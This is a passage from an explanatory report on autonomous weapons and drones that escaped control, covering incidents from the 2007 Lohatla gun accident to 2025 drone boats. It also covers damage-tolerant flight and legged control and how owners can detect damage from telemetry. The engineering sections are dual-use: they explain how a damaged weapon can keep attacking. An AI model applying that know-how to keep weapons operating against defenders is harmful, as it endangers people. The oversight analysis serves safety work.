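In the deadliest case, an anti-aircraft gun killed nine South African soldiers and injured 15 at the Lohatla training centre on 12 October 2007. The defence minister gave parliament the official account in *M Lekota on accident during operation Seboka* (Lekota, 2007). Soldiers were firing eight twin-barrelled 35mm Oerlikon guns, lined up 20 metres apart, at ground targets. The gun at the right-hand end had a stoppage, and technicians repaired it while the others kept firing. When its crew resumed firing, the gun swung all the way to the left and one barrel fired 15 to 20 shots along the line.

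No one could have reacted in time. Lekota's written statement put the burst at under a second. Mail & Guardian's *Lohatla gun tragedy followed technical repairs* (2007) reported one-eighth of a second, which is hard to believe because one barrel would have had to fire at least 120 shots a second. A third report said the gun fired eight shells in two seconds. The Register's *Cannon runs amok, kills nine fleshies* (2007) said that an officer had reportedly risked her life trying to stop the gun, and that it stopped firing when it ran out of ammunition. Even a two-second burst would have ended before she could do much.

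Early press reports raised the possibility of a computer error. The main advocate of this explanation was Richard Young, an electronics engineer who ran a defence company and had worked on upgrades to South African air-defence artillery in the 1990s. He told ITWeb that he had seen a gun go out of control several times in trials. He had also heard that Oerlikon had warned that this model was not designed for fully automatic control. A Jane's analyst quoted in Engadget's *Software glitch "unlikely" to blame for deadly cannon incident, expert says* (2007) said the incident was "not a robot gone out of control" and thought a jammed shell was more likely.

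A board of inquiry found that a connection had broken between the gearbox that turns the gun and the lever that selects its hand-operated drive, a mechanical cause that matched neither theory (Semono, 2008, *Lekota*). The board's technical committee learned that a pin had failed on a similar gun in another country and that the manufacturer had not told South Africa. Inspectors checked the army's 48 guns and found sheared pins in ten.

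The mechanical explanation is much better supported. Investigators had a broken part and the same kind of damage in a fifth of the fleet, while the software theory rested on older trials and hearsay. The guns were also in manual mode that day, in which the crew aims the gun and clamps it in position. A computer keeps the barrels within preset boundaries in electric mode. *Software acquitted* (Engelbrecht, 2008) reported that police investigators also ruled out a software glitch.

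Young still disagreed, but he now argued that someone had been negligent, because the gun apparently lacked its end-stops, physical barriers that prevent it from turning outside a set arc. He said the end-stops would also have disconnected its electrical and hydraulic systems. This criticism is compatible with the board's finding, since end-stops should contain a fault like a broken drive. The dispute is hard to settle from outside. Politicsweb's *RELEASE LOHATLHA REPORT* shows an opposition party still demanding publication of the full report after a later defence minister had confirmed that it was complete.

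There had been no obvious warning. Two days earlier, another battery had run the same exercise, and all eight guns had each fired 500 to 800 rounds without trouble.

### Shooting down one's own drone

Two air forces appear to have used a missile to stop an aircraft they could no longer control. The crew of the Reaper that headed for Tajikistan in 2009 would ordinarily have stopped it with an order, and firing on it from an F-15E was a last resort, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. The Air Force promised an investigation, Harwood reported. It is unclear why the drone's lost-link behaviour, if it was working, did not turn it back before the border.

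The Russian case is less certain. On 5 October 2024, videos from eastern Ukraine showed an aircraft firing at what was apparently an S-70 Okhotnik, a large Russian stealth drone. The Aviationist's *Insane Videos Show The Moment A Russian S-70 UCAV Is Shot Down* (2024) identified the attacker as a Russian fighter, probably a Su-57, and treated the claim that operators had lost control of the drone as unconfirmed. Jennings, in *Ukraine conflict*, wrote that the videos did not establish which type of fighter had fired. ABC News' *Ukraine downs a Russian warplane and Russia claims gains in the east* reported that Ukrainian forces said the same day that they had shot down a Russian plane there themselves.

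The S-70 was apparently on a combat trial. Euromaidan Press' *Russia’s S-70 Okhotnik crash casts doubt on Russian claims*, relying on the website Defence Blog, reports that the drone took off with a Su-57 from a base about 600 kilometres from the front. EurAsian Times' *Russia’s 1st “Stealth” Aircraft Shot Down* reports that the wreckage included the remains of a glide bomb. If the drone had stopped responding, Russia had good reason to destroy it before Ukraine could capture it intact.

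A missile doesn't depend on the drone's radio link or on-board software, so it can bring the drone down after both have failed. But a manned aircraft has to be close enough to fire it, and the pilot has little control over where the wreckage falls. The Reaper's crash caused no reported injuries or damage to civilian property, according to the U.S. Air Force. The aircraft that fell in Ukraine landed on a house, which caught fire.

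### Drone boats that stalled and accelerated

The US Navy had two accidents with autonomous boats during tests in 2025. In July, off California, one boat stalled. While officials were trying to fix the software, another autonomous boat hit the stalled boat's side and vaulted over its deck, according to Reuters. A few weeks earlier, an autonomous boat had suddenly accelerated while a crewed support boat was towing it. The support boat capsized and threw its captain into the water. Rescuers reached him, and he declined medical treatment.

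In the version of the report published by StratNews Global, a person with direct knowledge blamed both accidents on software failures combined with human error, including breakdowns in communication between the boats' on-board systems and separate autonomy software. This account is anonymous and carries less weight than an investigation.

In the collision, the first boat was a hazard even though it had stopped, because it lay in the path of another boat that did not avoid it. The tow accident shows that it is dangerous to assume a machine is off because it isn't driving itself. Before anyone attaches a line to an autonomous vessel, someone should physically disconnect its engine from its controls.

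### Comparing the cases

| Case | Cause | Duration | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oerlikon gun, 2007 | Broken part in the turning mechanism | Two seconds or less | Reportedly ran out of ammunition |
| MQ-9 Reaper, 2009 | Lost link, for reasons unknown at the time | Unclear | Missile damage, then a crash steered by the controller |
| Fire Scout, 2010 | Lost link and a software anomaly | About 30 minutes | Control from another ground station |
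| MQ-1B Predator, 2015 | Fuel leak and fire | Unclear | Crash |
| JLENS airship, 2015 | Failed sensor and broken tether; no batteries in the stop | About four hours | Trailing lines snagged in a wood |
| RQ-7 Shadow, 2017 | Lost link; route unexplained | Probably eight or nine hours in the air | Crash, possibly after running out of fuel |
| S-70, 2024 | Loss of control claimed but unconfirmed | Unclear | Missile, apparently Russian |
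| Drone-boat collision, 2025 | Reported software failure and human error | Unclear | Collision |
| Towed drone boat, 2025 | Reported software failure and human error | Unclear | Unclear |

Operators regained control in only two of these cases, and in one of them a missile had already disabled the engine. No automatic stop ended any of these losses of control. Stops that work rarely make the news, however, so these cases don't show that automatic stops usually fail. One did work in February 2009, when a Predator put itself into a spin.

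These cases are too few to give a failure rate, and nobody has published the total number of flights or firings needed to calculate one. Most involve large, expensive machines that crashed on land, crossed protected airspace or failed in front of cameras. If a small attack drone veers off course over a battlefield, there may be no investigation, and its owner may never learn what happened.

Investigations sometimes fail to explain why contact was lost. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Predator Dropped Comm Link* reports that a board examining the loss of a Predator in May 2009 ruled out weather, icing, the crew, fuel starvation and maintenance, but could not say why contact had failed. The Air Force's report on the Predator that vanished in September 2017 also gave a lost link as the cause, without explaining why the link was lost.

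### Whether any machine chose its own objective

No published finding identifies a machine that chose its own objective. Investigators traced the Oerlikon accident to a broken part, the airship's escape to a failed sensor and missing batteries, and the 2015 Predator crash to a fire. The Navy attributed the Fire Scout's flight to a software anomaly, though this is known mainly from statements to the press. A widely repeated 2023 story about a drone that killed its operator involved no real aircraft.

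The causes of the Reaper, Shadow and S-70 incidents have not been publicly established. An autopilot that simply held a heading could have carried the Shadow hundreds of miles, though its journey may look purposeful. People chose the Reaper's targets, and the Shadow was a reconnaissance aircraft. Nothing published about either suggests that it had software for setting itself a new mission. Much less is known about the S-70's software, although its developers reportedly intended a Su-57 pilot to control the aircraft.

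The drone boats probably came closest to planning their own actions, and their reported fault was poor communication between programs. These cases give an owner good reason to suspect a fault or programming error first when a machine stops responding. They offer almost no evidence about machines that can form their own plans, because few if any of the machines involved could do so.

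## How a damaged machine keeps carrying out its task

In 2008, a small unmanned jet took off from Aberdeen Proving Ground, shed more than half of one wing as its developers had planned, and landed itself. It used damage-tolerant control, which re-estimates what a damaged machine can do and reassigns the work among its remaining parts. Most people who develop these methods want to save expensive aircraft or keep robots working where nobody can repair them, but the same methods could let an autonomous weapon continue an attack after being hit.

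### The control loop

An autopilot's repeated measurements and corrections form a control loop. The loop makes up for some damage without being specially designed to, because it responds to departures from the plan whatever their cause.

Suppose an autopilot wants a roll rate of 10 degrees per second (all the numbers in this example are invented). Each degree of aileron, the hinged surface that rolls the aircraft, produces b = 2 degrees per second of roll. For each degree per second that the roll falls short, the autopilot applies K = 10 degrees of aileron. The roll rate settles at

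10 × (K × b) / (1 + K × b)

which is 9.5 degrees per second. If damage halves b, the roll rate drops only to 9.1. Without feedback, the same damage would have cut it by half. But the aileron now has to move 9.1 degrees instead of 4.8, so it is working nearly twice as hard for slightly less roll.

Passive tolerance means using a single fixed controller with enough margin to cope with a range of faults. The controller acts immediately and doesn't diagnose the fault, so it can't act on a wrong diagnosis. But a controller that reacts strongly to small errors also reacts strongly to sensor noise, and it can make the aircraft oscillate if its corrections arrive late. The designer also has to choose the margin before knowing what will break.

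Active tolerance changes the controller after the damage occurs. The machine detects a fault from its sensor data, re-estimates what each part can still do, and reassigns the work. This can cope with much worse damage, but a wrong estimate may make a healthy machine fly badly.

### Reassigning the work

Control allocation is the step that divides a command among the available actuators. Suppose an invented aircraft has three control surfaces that can all roll it. At full deflection, the first produces 4 units of roll and the other two produce 2 units each. Each setting can range from −1 to +1, and the autopilot needs 6 units:

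4u₁ + 2u₂ + 2u₃ = 6

Many combinations would work. A common choice is the least-squares solution, which minimizes u₁² + u₂² + u₃² and so avoids large deflections. It deflects each surface in proportion to its effectiveness. The squares of the effectiveness figures sum to 16 + 4 + 4 = 24, so the first surface is set to 4 × 6/24 = 1 and the others to 2 × 6/24 = 0.5.

If damage halves the effect of the first surface and the allocator keeps the old settings, the aircraft gets only 4 units of roll. Once the allocator re-estimates the first surface's effectiveness as 2, the squares of the three effectiveness values add up to 12, and all three settings become 2 × 6/12 = 1. The aircraft again gets its 6 units.

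| Condition of the first surface | Settings | Roll produced | Maximum roll |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy | 1, 0.5, 0.5 | 6 | 8 |
| Half its effect lost | 1, 1, 1 | 6 | 6 |
| Lost completely | 0, 1, 1 | 4 | 4 |

Adaptation can hide damage until the aircraft has no reserve left. The aircraft rolls equally well in the first two rows, but in the second it has no reserve. If a gust requires 7 units, the healthy aircraft can supply them and the damaged one can't. If the first surface then fails completely, the damaged aircraft's maximum drops to 4 and it can no longer do its task.

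An owner who receives telemetry can tell that the aircraft is short of control reserve, because two of its control surfaces have moved from half deflection to full. The force under attack sees only an aircraft that rolls normally. It might learn more by making the aircraft turn hard, since the shortage is visible only when the aircraft needs the reserve.

The simple least-squares formula ignores the limits on each surface. For 7 units it would set the healthy first surface to about 1.17, which is impossible. A quadratic optimiser, which minimises the same sum of squares within the limits, would choose 1, 0.75 and 0.75. *Fault Tolerant Control of Multirotor UAV for Piloted Outdoor Flights* (2020) describes a similar choice between the two methods for multirotor drones. The simple formula is enough if the designer does not restrict the twisting force on the body. Otherwise, an optimiser can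 enforce the restriction.

Engineers say a machine degrades gracefully when it gets worse in stages as damage accumulates, whereas an ordinary machine would fail all at once. A defender's hit that once would have disabled the machine may therefore only use up some of its reserve.

### An aircraft with most of a wing missing

The jet at Aberdeen was a scale model of the F/A-18 fighter. Rockwell Collins, an avionics company, flew it under a contract with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. In April 2007, the model dropped its right aileron in flight on command, then recovered and landed automatically. Gavrilets (2008), in *Damage Tolerant Flight Control Systems for Unmanned Aircraft*, describes two harder tests on 22 April 2008. The model ejected 41% of its right wing on the first flight and 60% on the second. The percentages are of area moment, which gives more weight to the parts of the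 wing farther from the body.

The control system worked in two steps:

1. One program restored control within about a second. The damaged aircraft was rolling toward its missing wing, and the surfaces that should have stopped it had already reached their limits. The program changed the attitude of the whole aircraft so that the airflow over it supplied some of the force that the surfaces could not.
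2. A second program restored the quality of flight over about a minute. It compared the aircraft's response with a model of how it should respond, and strengthened the autopilot's corrections until the two matched.

On the flight with 60% of the wing moment gone, the second program strengthened the corrections by 40%, and the typical roll error fell from 4.1 to 2.4 degrees. The aircraft then landed itself less than a metre from its intended line. When the team briefly switched off the first program in flight to show what it contributed, the aircraft banked to 90 degrees and lost height.

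DARPA said the next step was to put the technology into an operational military drone, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. The tests continued on the model. In 2010, FlightGlobal reported that the model had landed after losing 80% of its right wing and, on another flight, after losing 60% of that wing and 30% of the right rudder and stabiliser.

These results are impressive, but they come from the developer and describe single flights. In Gavrilets's simulated landings in varying wind and turbulence, all the aircraft survived 20% damage, but only 90% survived 30% damage. If those percentages measure damage in the same way as the flight tests, then landing with 60% of the wing gone took some luck with the weather. In the flight tests, a panel also came off cleanly, and the computer, sensors and power supply stayed intact. A missile might damage all three, as the engine fire did on the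 Predator that crashed in 2015.

The company sold flight control and navigation equipment from the same product line to Raytheon, for a loitering munition (a weapon that circles until it finds a target), and to the maker of the Shadow, the type of drone that later flew from Arizona to Colorado. These sales don't show that either machine carried the damage-tolerant software.

### Drones that keep flying by spinning

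A quadcopter has less redundancy than an aeroplane with several control surfaces. Its four propellers control four things: total thrust, pitch (tipping forward or back), roll (tipping sideways) and yaw (the direction it faces). It can't control all four if it loses a propeller.

The most common strategy for a quadrotor that has lost a rotor is to give up control of yaw, according to *Upset Recovery Control for Quadrotors Subjected to a Complete Rotor Failure* (2020). The drone spins continuously while the centre of the spin stays in one place, which engineers call relaxed hovering. The damaged drone can apply a turning force in only one direction about one of its axes. The spin keeps changing where that axis points, so the errors the drone cannot correct cancel out over each rotation.

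In a test reported in *Stability and control of a quadrocopter* (2014), Mueller and D'Andrea disabled one propeller of a half-kilogram drone while it hovered at two metres. The drone first used two opposite propellers to build up its spin, and after 0.62 seconds it was turning fast enough for a new controller to take over. The controller moved the drone sideways by tilting the axis of its spin. The drone shifted one metre on command and landed softly while turning a little more than twice a second.

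The same drone shows how a reserve runs out. It weighs 4.9 newtons, and each propeller can produce at most 3.8.

- With all four propellers, each carries about 1.2 newtons.
- With one propeller lost, the two hardest-working ones need about 2.05 newtons each.
- With two opposite propellers lost, the remaining two need 2.45 newtons each. The drone still took off, moved and landed, but it stayed about 2.4 metres away from its intended height because spinning reduced the propellers' thrust.
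- With three propellers lost, the last one would need 5.4 newtons. The drone could not do this, so Mueller and D'Andrea showed it only in a simulation that doubled the maximum thrust.

Mueller and D'Andrea left fault detection for later work and flew the drone in a laboratory arena. Soon afterwards, *Quadrocopter failsafe algorithm* (Mueller, 2014) showed a person piloting a quadcopter by hand after a motor failure, without the cameras that track drones in such a laboratory.

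A drone that starts to spin may still be under good control and heading for its target, though someone watching would probably conclude that it was out of control. Whether it is still dangerous depends on the weapon. A fixed gun would be very hard to aim from a drone spinning twice a second. A one-way attack drone only has to reach the right place, although that place may be hard to locate with a spinning camera. Designers can use six or more propellers so that a drone flies normally after one fails, and an observer might then see no sign of the damage.

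### Robots that search for a new way to walk

The aircraft and quadcopter controllers relied on engineers' knowledge of flight. In *Robots that can adapt like animals* (2014), Cully, Clune and colleagues instead had a damaged six-legged robot search for a way of moving that still worked, without diagnosing what had broken. They argued that engineers can't foresee every kind of damage, and that robots that diagnose themselves often fail because the diagnosis is wrong or nobody has supplied a suitable plan.

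Before the robot walked, a computer simulated millions of gaits on an undamaged body. It sorted them by how long each leg touched the ground and kept the fastest gait of each kind, which left a map of about 13,000 gaits. When the robot's speed dropped, it picked a promising gait from the map, tried it, and measured its speed with a depth camera. A statistical model then revised the predicted speeds of that gait and similar ones. If a gait that relied on the middle left leg failed, for example, the robot became less likely to try others that relied on that leg. The search ended when a gait reached more than 90% of the highest speed still predicted for any gait in the map.

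The researchers compared the results with a standard hand-designed gait. The table gives median speeds in metres per second:

| Condition | Standard gait | After adaptation | Share of healthy adapted speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undamaged | 0.24 | 0.32 | 100% |
| One leg shortened by half | 0.04 | 0.24 | 75% |
| One leg without power | 0.03 | 0.22 | 69% |
| One leg missing | 0.04 | 0.21 | 66% |
| Two legs missing | 0.05 | 0.17 | 53% |

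Any of these injuries nearly stopped the robot when it used its standard gait, but with adaptation it lost between a quarter and half of its speed. Adapting typically took about a minute and eight attempts. The method also worked on a robotic arm that had to drop a ball into a bin with its joints stuck or offset in 14 ways. This evidence is stronger than that from the F/A-18 flights because the team repeated each test on the walking robot 40 times.

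A walking robot can survive a minute of failed attempts to adapt to damage, but an aircraft that has lost part of a wing cannot. During that minute the robot moves oddly and is nearly harmless, which helps a defender on the ground. The odd movement can also mislead the defender, because the robot may be about to recover.

Early versions of this method treated each attempt separately, although a real robot starts each attempt from wherever the last one left it. In *Reset-free Trial-and-Error Learning for Robot Damage Recovery*, Chatzilygeroudis, Vassiliades and Mouret (2016) accounted for this by having damaged robots adapt while travelling to a series of targets in an arena with obstacles. Without human help, the robots recovered most of their ability to move.

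A gait that works in a short test may not keep working. *Persistent Profile-Guided Reset-Free Recovery Improves Final Gait Selection after Irreversible Leg Damage* (2026) addresses this by running gaits repeatedly in advance to learn how they perform after the first few steps. On 108 simulated tasks, the robots ended up with better gaits after amputations, fractures and locked joints.

### Learned controllers since 2025

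Newer controllers work without a separate search. Developers train them in simulation on many different bodies or faults, using reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to raise a numerical score.

In *LocoFormer*, Liu, Pathak and Agarwal (2025) of the robotics company Skild AI trained a single controller on about 100,000 randomly generated robots with legs or wheels. The controller has no description of its body, so it infers what body it has from how the body responds to its commands, using a memory of up to about 18 seconds. The team then damaged real robots in ways that the training had not included. When they locked one knee of a walking four-legged robot, it tipped forward, shifted its weight onto the other three legs and was walking again after two or three seconds. When they cut off its lower legs, it stepped in place for seven or eight seconds and then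 began to move by taking large swings from the thigh, although a figure caption gives "tens of seconds" for this recovery. A robot with locked wheels started walking, and went back to rolling when the team unlocked them.

The 2014 walking robot took about a minute to recover, so this is a large improvement if it is reliable. But these are a developer's demonstrations, and Liu and colleagues give no success rates for the damage tests. Their systematic tests measured how well the controller handled ten undamaged robots it had not seen before.

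Some teams prefer to identify the fault explicitly. Turrisi, Pali and colleagues (2026), in *Mixture-of-Experts RL for Fault-Tolerant Legged Locomotion*, trained a specialised controller for each failure case and a network to detect which legs had failed. In simulation, this did better than a single controller of similar size, especially when both hind legs failed. When the team switched off both hind legs on a real robot, it dragged itself back to its starting point with its front legs. Later, with one hind leg disabled, it crossed rocky ground on the other three.

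Cully and colleagues' objection to diagnosis still partly applies here. Turrisi and colleagues trained for four conditions, including the undamaged one, and warn that training becomes less efficient as the number of conditions grows. Explicit diagnosis seems better for faults that engineers can list in advance, and LocoFormer's approach seems better for other faults.

In *Learning Fault-Tolerant Locomotion with Adaptive Gait Timing*, Gravina, Rossini and colleagues (2026) point out that a heavy robot has less motor strength to spare and can't recover with very fast steps, as small ones often do. Their controller for a 68-kilogram four-legged robot infers a loss of motor power from the robot's motion and changes the timing of its steps. They tested it on uneven ground in simulation and on flat ground with the real robot. A weapon that carries armour and ammunition would face the same problem,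 so results from small laboratory robots probably overstate how well it would cope with damage.

*Reconfigurable legged metamachines that run on autonomous modular legs* (Yu, Matthews and colleagues, 2025) describes robots built from modules that each have a battery, a motor, sensors and a processor. A single controller kept a five-module robot moving after the team severed different combinations of modules, including combinations that were not used in training. A severed module can roll or jump by itself, so a defender who blew such a machine apart would have to check every piece. In these experiments, however, the controller ran on a remote computer connected to the modules over Wi-Fi, so jamming the connection would probably have stopped them all. The team says the programs are small enough in principle to run on the modules.

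Movement is only part of most tasks. *FT-WBC* (2026) notes that when a legged robot carries an arm, a failed leg motor also affects whether the arm can reach and hold things steadily. A legged machine with a gun would have the same problem, and might limp to within range of its target but be unable to aim.

### What stays the same after damage

All these methods change how the machine carries out its task without changing its objective. Control allocation changes the estimate of what each surface can do, the F/A-18's second program changed the strength of its corrections, and the six-legged robot changed its gait. The six-legged robot's designers chose speed as its measure of performance, and that measure stayed the same when two legs were missing. Chatzilygeroudis and colleagues' robots kept travelling to the same targets.

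The machines do give up some lesser aims, which their engineers chose in advance. The quadcopter stops controlling the direction it faces. During training, Turrisi and colleagues scored their robot on how well it followed the commanded speed, whatever had failed. They also scored it on keeping its body at the right height and level from front to back, except when two legs had failed, because a robot dragging itself along cannot do either.

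That ranking matters a great deal in a weapon. Suppose a damaged drone can't both reach its target and stay outside a forbidden area. If its designers ranked reaching the target higher, the drone will cut through the area, so the damage will have removed a safety limit without stopping the attack. If they ranked the limit higher, the drone will abandon the attack.

Damage-tolerant control can also make a weapon easier to stop safely. Gravina and colleagues want a damaged robot to continue operating "or at least reach a safe state". A drone that can still steer can fly to an empty field instead of falling on whatever is below. A sensible rule would have the weapon disarm once damage has used up a set share of its reserve, then land safely with whatever control it has left. The allocator already has the figures this rule needs. In the invented aircraft above, the maximum roll falls from 8 to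 6 after the first hit, so a limit of 7 would end the attack then, even though the aircraft still flies well.

### Damage to recognition and memory

The machines in these experiments could still measure how well they were doing. But damage to a weapon's sensors, recognition software or memory can make it pursue something other than its assigned goal, even though its instructions haven't changed and its steering still works.

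In an invented example, a weapon instructed to attack military lorries flies over 100 lorries, of which 10 are military. Before it is damaged, its recognition software correctly identifies 9 of the military lorries and mistakes 1 of the 90 civilian lorries for a military one, so 9 of the 10 lorries it would attack are military. Then a fragment cracks its camera lens. The software now identifies only 6 of the military lorries and mistakes 27 civilian ones for military. The weapon is still following the same instruction, but 27 of the 33 lorries it would now attack are civilian.

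Memory can fail in a similar way. Suppose a weapon stores its target's position as a whole number of metres east of a reference point, written in binary digits that are each worth twice the one to their right. If damage flips the digit worth 4,096, the stored position shifts by about 4.1 kilometres, and the weapon flies there as accurately as it would have flown to the original position. Designers can guard against this by storing a check value with the number, so that the weapon can detect the change and cancel the attack. Losing other records could be just as serious, since a weapon without its list of protected sites might treat a hospital as an ordinary building.

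A homing missile can also switch targets without any change to its instructions, because it steers towards whatever its seeker is tracking. If a damaged seeker loses a tank and picks up a burning car nearby, the missile will steer towards the car just as well.

Damage to a machine's body can distort its estimates of its own motion. Many legged robots estimate their speed partly from which feet are touching the ground. Turrisi and colleagues note that these estimates can become much less accurate when a robot drags its body, so they trained a network to estimate speed in another way. A machine that learns by trial and error is especially vulnerable to such errors. If the six-legged robot's depth camera were damaged and measured a high speed while the robot shook in place, the search would settle on that gait because it would pass the test.

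In all these cases, the machine still has a goal, but not the one its owner gave it. An undamaged machine can behave the same way if it learned the wrong goal in training. Damage-tolerant control makes the danger worse, because a weapon with a cracked lens may choose the wrong lorry and still reach it with a broken wing.

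## Diagnosing damage from the machine's own data

An owner who still receives telemetry can look for damage by comparing the weapon's behavior with that of a healthy one. The owner predicts the next measurement, subtracts the prediction from the actual sensor reading, and raises an alarm if the difference is too large. The owner then works out which part is at fault and decides whether the weapon should carry on. The same data can help distinguish a broken part from a false signal or an intruder.

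### Predicting and comparing

The prediction comes from a model of the healthy machine. For example, if a drone's motors receive a command that should make it roll at 10 degrees per second and its gyroscope measures 9.2, the residual (the measurement minus the prediction) is −0.8 degrees per second.

One residual of this size means little, because gyroscope readings jitter and gusts push the drone about. The owner needs to know how much the residuals vary on healthy flights. Suppose their standard deviation, σ, is 0.4 degrees per second. The residual of −0.8 is then 2σ from zero, and noise alone produces one at least that large about once in 22 readings.

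### Setting the threshold

A common rule is to raise an alarm whenever a residual is more than 3σ from zero, which is 1.2 degrees per second for this drone. If the noise follows a bell-shaped Gaussian distribution and is independent from one reading to the next, a healthy machine crosses this threshold once in 370.4 readings on average. *New Sensitizing Runs Rules for Shewhart type Control Charts with Applications* (2010) quotes the same figure for the equivalent chart in factory quality control. At 10 readings a second, a healthy drone would raise about 97 false alarms an hour, and a crew would soon stop paying attention to them.

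The owner could require three exceedances in a row. False alarms would then occur about once every 59 days of continuous flight, but the test would be slow to detect real damage. If a broken part shifts the residual permanently by 2σ, each reading has only a 16% chance of crossing the threshold, and it takes about 30 seconds on average to get three exceedances in a row.

Much of this delay comes from throwing information away. *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (2021) points out that a test of the latest reading alone ignores everything the earlier readings showed. A cumulative-sum test keeps a running total instead. With residuals measured in units of σ, the rule is

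new total = max(0, old total + residual − K)

and the alarm sounds when the total passes a threshold H. Take a reference value K of 1 and an H of 8. Residuals of 2.4, 1.1 and 2.9 raise the total to 1.4, then 1.5, then 3.4, although none of them would cross the 3σ threshold. On a healthy machine each reading lowers the total by 1 on average, so it keeps returning to zero. After a 2σ shift each reading raises it by 1 on average. A second total, with the sign of the residual reversed, can watch for shifts in the other direction.

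Sandeep and Mukhopadhyay (2024), in *A Multi-objective Economic Statistical Design of CUSUM Chart*, use a standard approximation for the average number of readings before an alarm:

N = (e^(−2Δb) + 2Δb − 1) / (2Δ²)

Here Δ is the shift minus K, and b is H + 1.166. For a 2σ shift, Δ is 1 and b is 9.166, so N is about 8.7 readings, or 0.9 seconds. With no shift, Δ is −1 and N is about 46 million readings, or 53 days. When the shift equals K, N is b².

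The table compares the average wait for an alarm under the three tests:

| Lasting shift in the residual | One reading beyond 3σ | Three in a row beyond 3σ | Cumulative sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (false alarm) | 37 seconds | 59 days | 53 days |
| 0.5σ | 16 seconds | 4.4 days | 32 minutes |
| 1σ | 4.4 seconds | 2.4 hours | 8.4 seconds |
| 2σ | 0.6 seconds | 30 seconds | 0.9 seconds |

The cumulative sum is clearly the best of the three for detecting a lasting shift. Its column covers shifts in only one direction, and watching for both would reduce the 53 days to about 26.

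Real flights will produce more false alarms than the table suggests, because the noise in one reading is not independent of the noise in the next. A gust that lasts one second pushes ten readings the same way, so three readings in a row would exceed the threshold much more often than once in 59 days. The gust would also drive up the cumulative sum. An owner should therefore tune the thresholds on recorded flights. *UAV-SEAD* (2026) provides real drone flight logs for developing such tests.

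Adding alarm rules can also cause more false alarms. A well-known set from the Western Electric company triggers an alarm on several suspicious patterns as well as on a single reading beyond 3σ. According to *New Sensitizing Runs Rules*, this set cuts the average run between false alarms from 370.4 readings to 94.75, which would mean about 380 false alarms an hour on the invented drone.

The best test also depends on how the part fails. In the spacecraft experiments in *Fault-Tolerant Spacecraft Attitude Determination using State Estimation Techniques* (2025), a check on single readings worked well for brief spikes in a sensor's output but poorly when the sensor dropped out intermittently. A check over a sequence of readings detected the persistent fault, so an owner would probably want both checks.

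### Finding the faulty part

After an alarm, the owner still has to find which part is at fault, because the right response depends on the part. A drone with a faulty gyroscope can switch to a spare, but one with a chipped propeller may need to land. Finding the faulty part is called isolation, and the usual method is to compute several residuals that respond to different faults.

Suppose the invented drone carries two gyroscopes and measures the current in each motor. Four faults would leave different patterns:

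| Fault | Roll rate differs from prediction | Gyroscopes disagree | Motor current differs from prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chipped propeller | Yes | No | Yes |
| Faulty main gyroscope | Yes | Yes | No |
| Faulty current sensor | No | No | Yes |
| Load has shifted | Yes | No | No |

*Formally expressing the semantics of observer-based fault detection software* (2013) reports an experiment on a helicopter under automatic control. Three faults occurred one after another, and each of three detectors responded to only one of them.

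Two faults at once are harder to diagnose. A shifted load together with a faulty current sensor would produce exactly the same row as a chipped propeller. *UAV-SEAD* cites earlier work that identified stuck and slowly drifting sensors as especially difficult. For example, a gyroscope stuck at zero reads correctly as long as the drone isn't rolling.

When several explanations fit the data equally well, the owner can sometimes tell them apart by making the drone move. *Online input design for discrimination of linear models using concave minimization* (2024) describes how to calculate test inputs that distinguish between possible faults while disturbing the machine as little as possible. In one simulation, the method identified the right model among nearly identical candidates after 400 time steps. At 10 steps a second, that would take 40 seconds, which may be acceptable for a drone circling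 over an empty field but is far too long for one in its final dive.

A diagnostic system with high published accuracy may still be unreliable in use. *A Machine Learning Framework for Fault Detection, Isolation, and Severity Prediction* (2026) mentions an earlier system that diagnosed drone sensor faults with up to 99.6% accuracy in simulation but had not yet been properly validated in real flight. If it were that accurate in flight, for healthy and faulty drones alike, and one flight in 1,000 had a sensor fault, then 1,000 flights would produce about one true alarm and four false ones. The owner would still have to check most alarms by some other means.

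### When adaptation hides the damage

*Formally expressing the semantics of observer-based fault detection software* notes that feedback generally weakens the effect of a fault, which makes the fault harder to detect. In the earlier autopilot example, halving the aileron's effect cut the roll rate only from 9.5 to 9.1 degrees per second, a drop that an owner might attribute to wind.

The damage is obvious if the model uses the aileron's actual position. The autopilot had moved the aileron to 9.1 degrees, and a healthy aileron at that angle would roll the aircraft at 18.2 degrees per second. The residual is therefore about −9, not −0.4.

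An adaptive controller can erase this larger residual too. Once it lowers its estimate of the aileron's effect from 2 degrees per second to 1 for each degree of movement, it predicts a roll rate of 9.1 degrees per second, which matches the gyroscope's measurement. The residual is then zero even though the aileron is still broken, and the evidence of damage is the drop in the controller's estimate.

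Engineers diagnose damage by watching the control software's fault estimates. The controller in *Learning-Oriented Fault-Tolerant Control for UAVs with Time-Varying Fault Estimation* (2026) estimates the faults in a drone's sensors and actuators and corrects for them before they spread through the control loop. The corrected measurements could look normal even when the drone is damaged, so an owner would want the drone to transmit the fault estimates as well. A simpler precaution is to run a second copy of the model of the undamaged drone, which the adaptive software is not allowed to change.

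Another clue is a change in the strength of the controller's corrections, which can mean either a broken part or a badly tuned controller. *Experimental Flight Testing of a Fault-Tolerant Adaptive Autopilot for Fixed-Wing Aircraft* (2022) tracks the settings that control this strength in an aircraft whose left aileron had stuck at an unknown angle. It also shows the autopilot adapting in a simulation of a fault-free aircraft after the researchers deliberately weakened the autopilot's original settings.

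Control effort is how hard the actuators are working. In the earlier example, it rose when the control surfaces moved from half deflection to full. It is easy to measure, and the owner should compare it with healthy flights in the same weather and at the same speed. The remaining margin is harder to measure. *Viability under Degraded Control Authority* (2023) considers faults such as saturation, in which a larger command produces no more effect. An actuator with this fault might show no symptoms in gentle flight.

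### Deciding whether to continue

When deciding whether a damaged drone has enough control left to continue, the owner should allow for error in the estimate of that control. Suppose the drone has an estimated 6 units of roll control left and the worst expected gust requires 5.5. If the estimate could be off by 1 unit, the drone may have only 5, and it should turn back.

The weapon's owner can set different thresholds for different responses. A fairly weak alarm should be enough to suspend the weapon's authority to fire, because suspension has little downside and can be reversed. Destroying the weapon should require stronger evidence, because the loss is large and permanent. With a single threshold for both, the owner would either destroy healthy weapons or leave damaged ones armed for too long.

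The flight data does not show whether the weapon can still recognise its target. The cracked lens in the earlier example would leave every gyroscope and motor reading normal. To test recognition, the owner could point the camera at a known object and check whether the software identifies it correctly. A few correct answers would not prove much, since the damage might matter only in poor light or at long range.

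### Faults, false signals and intruders

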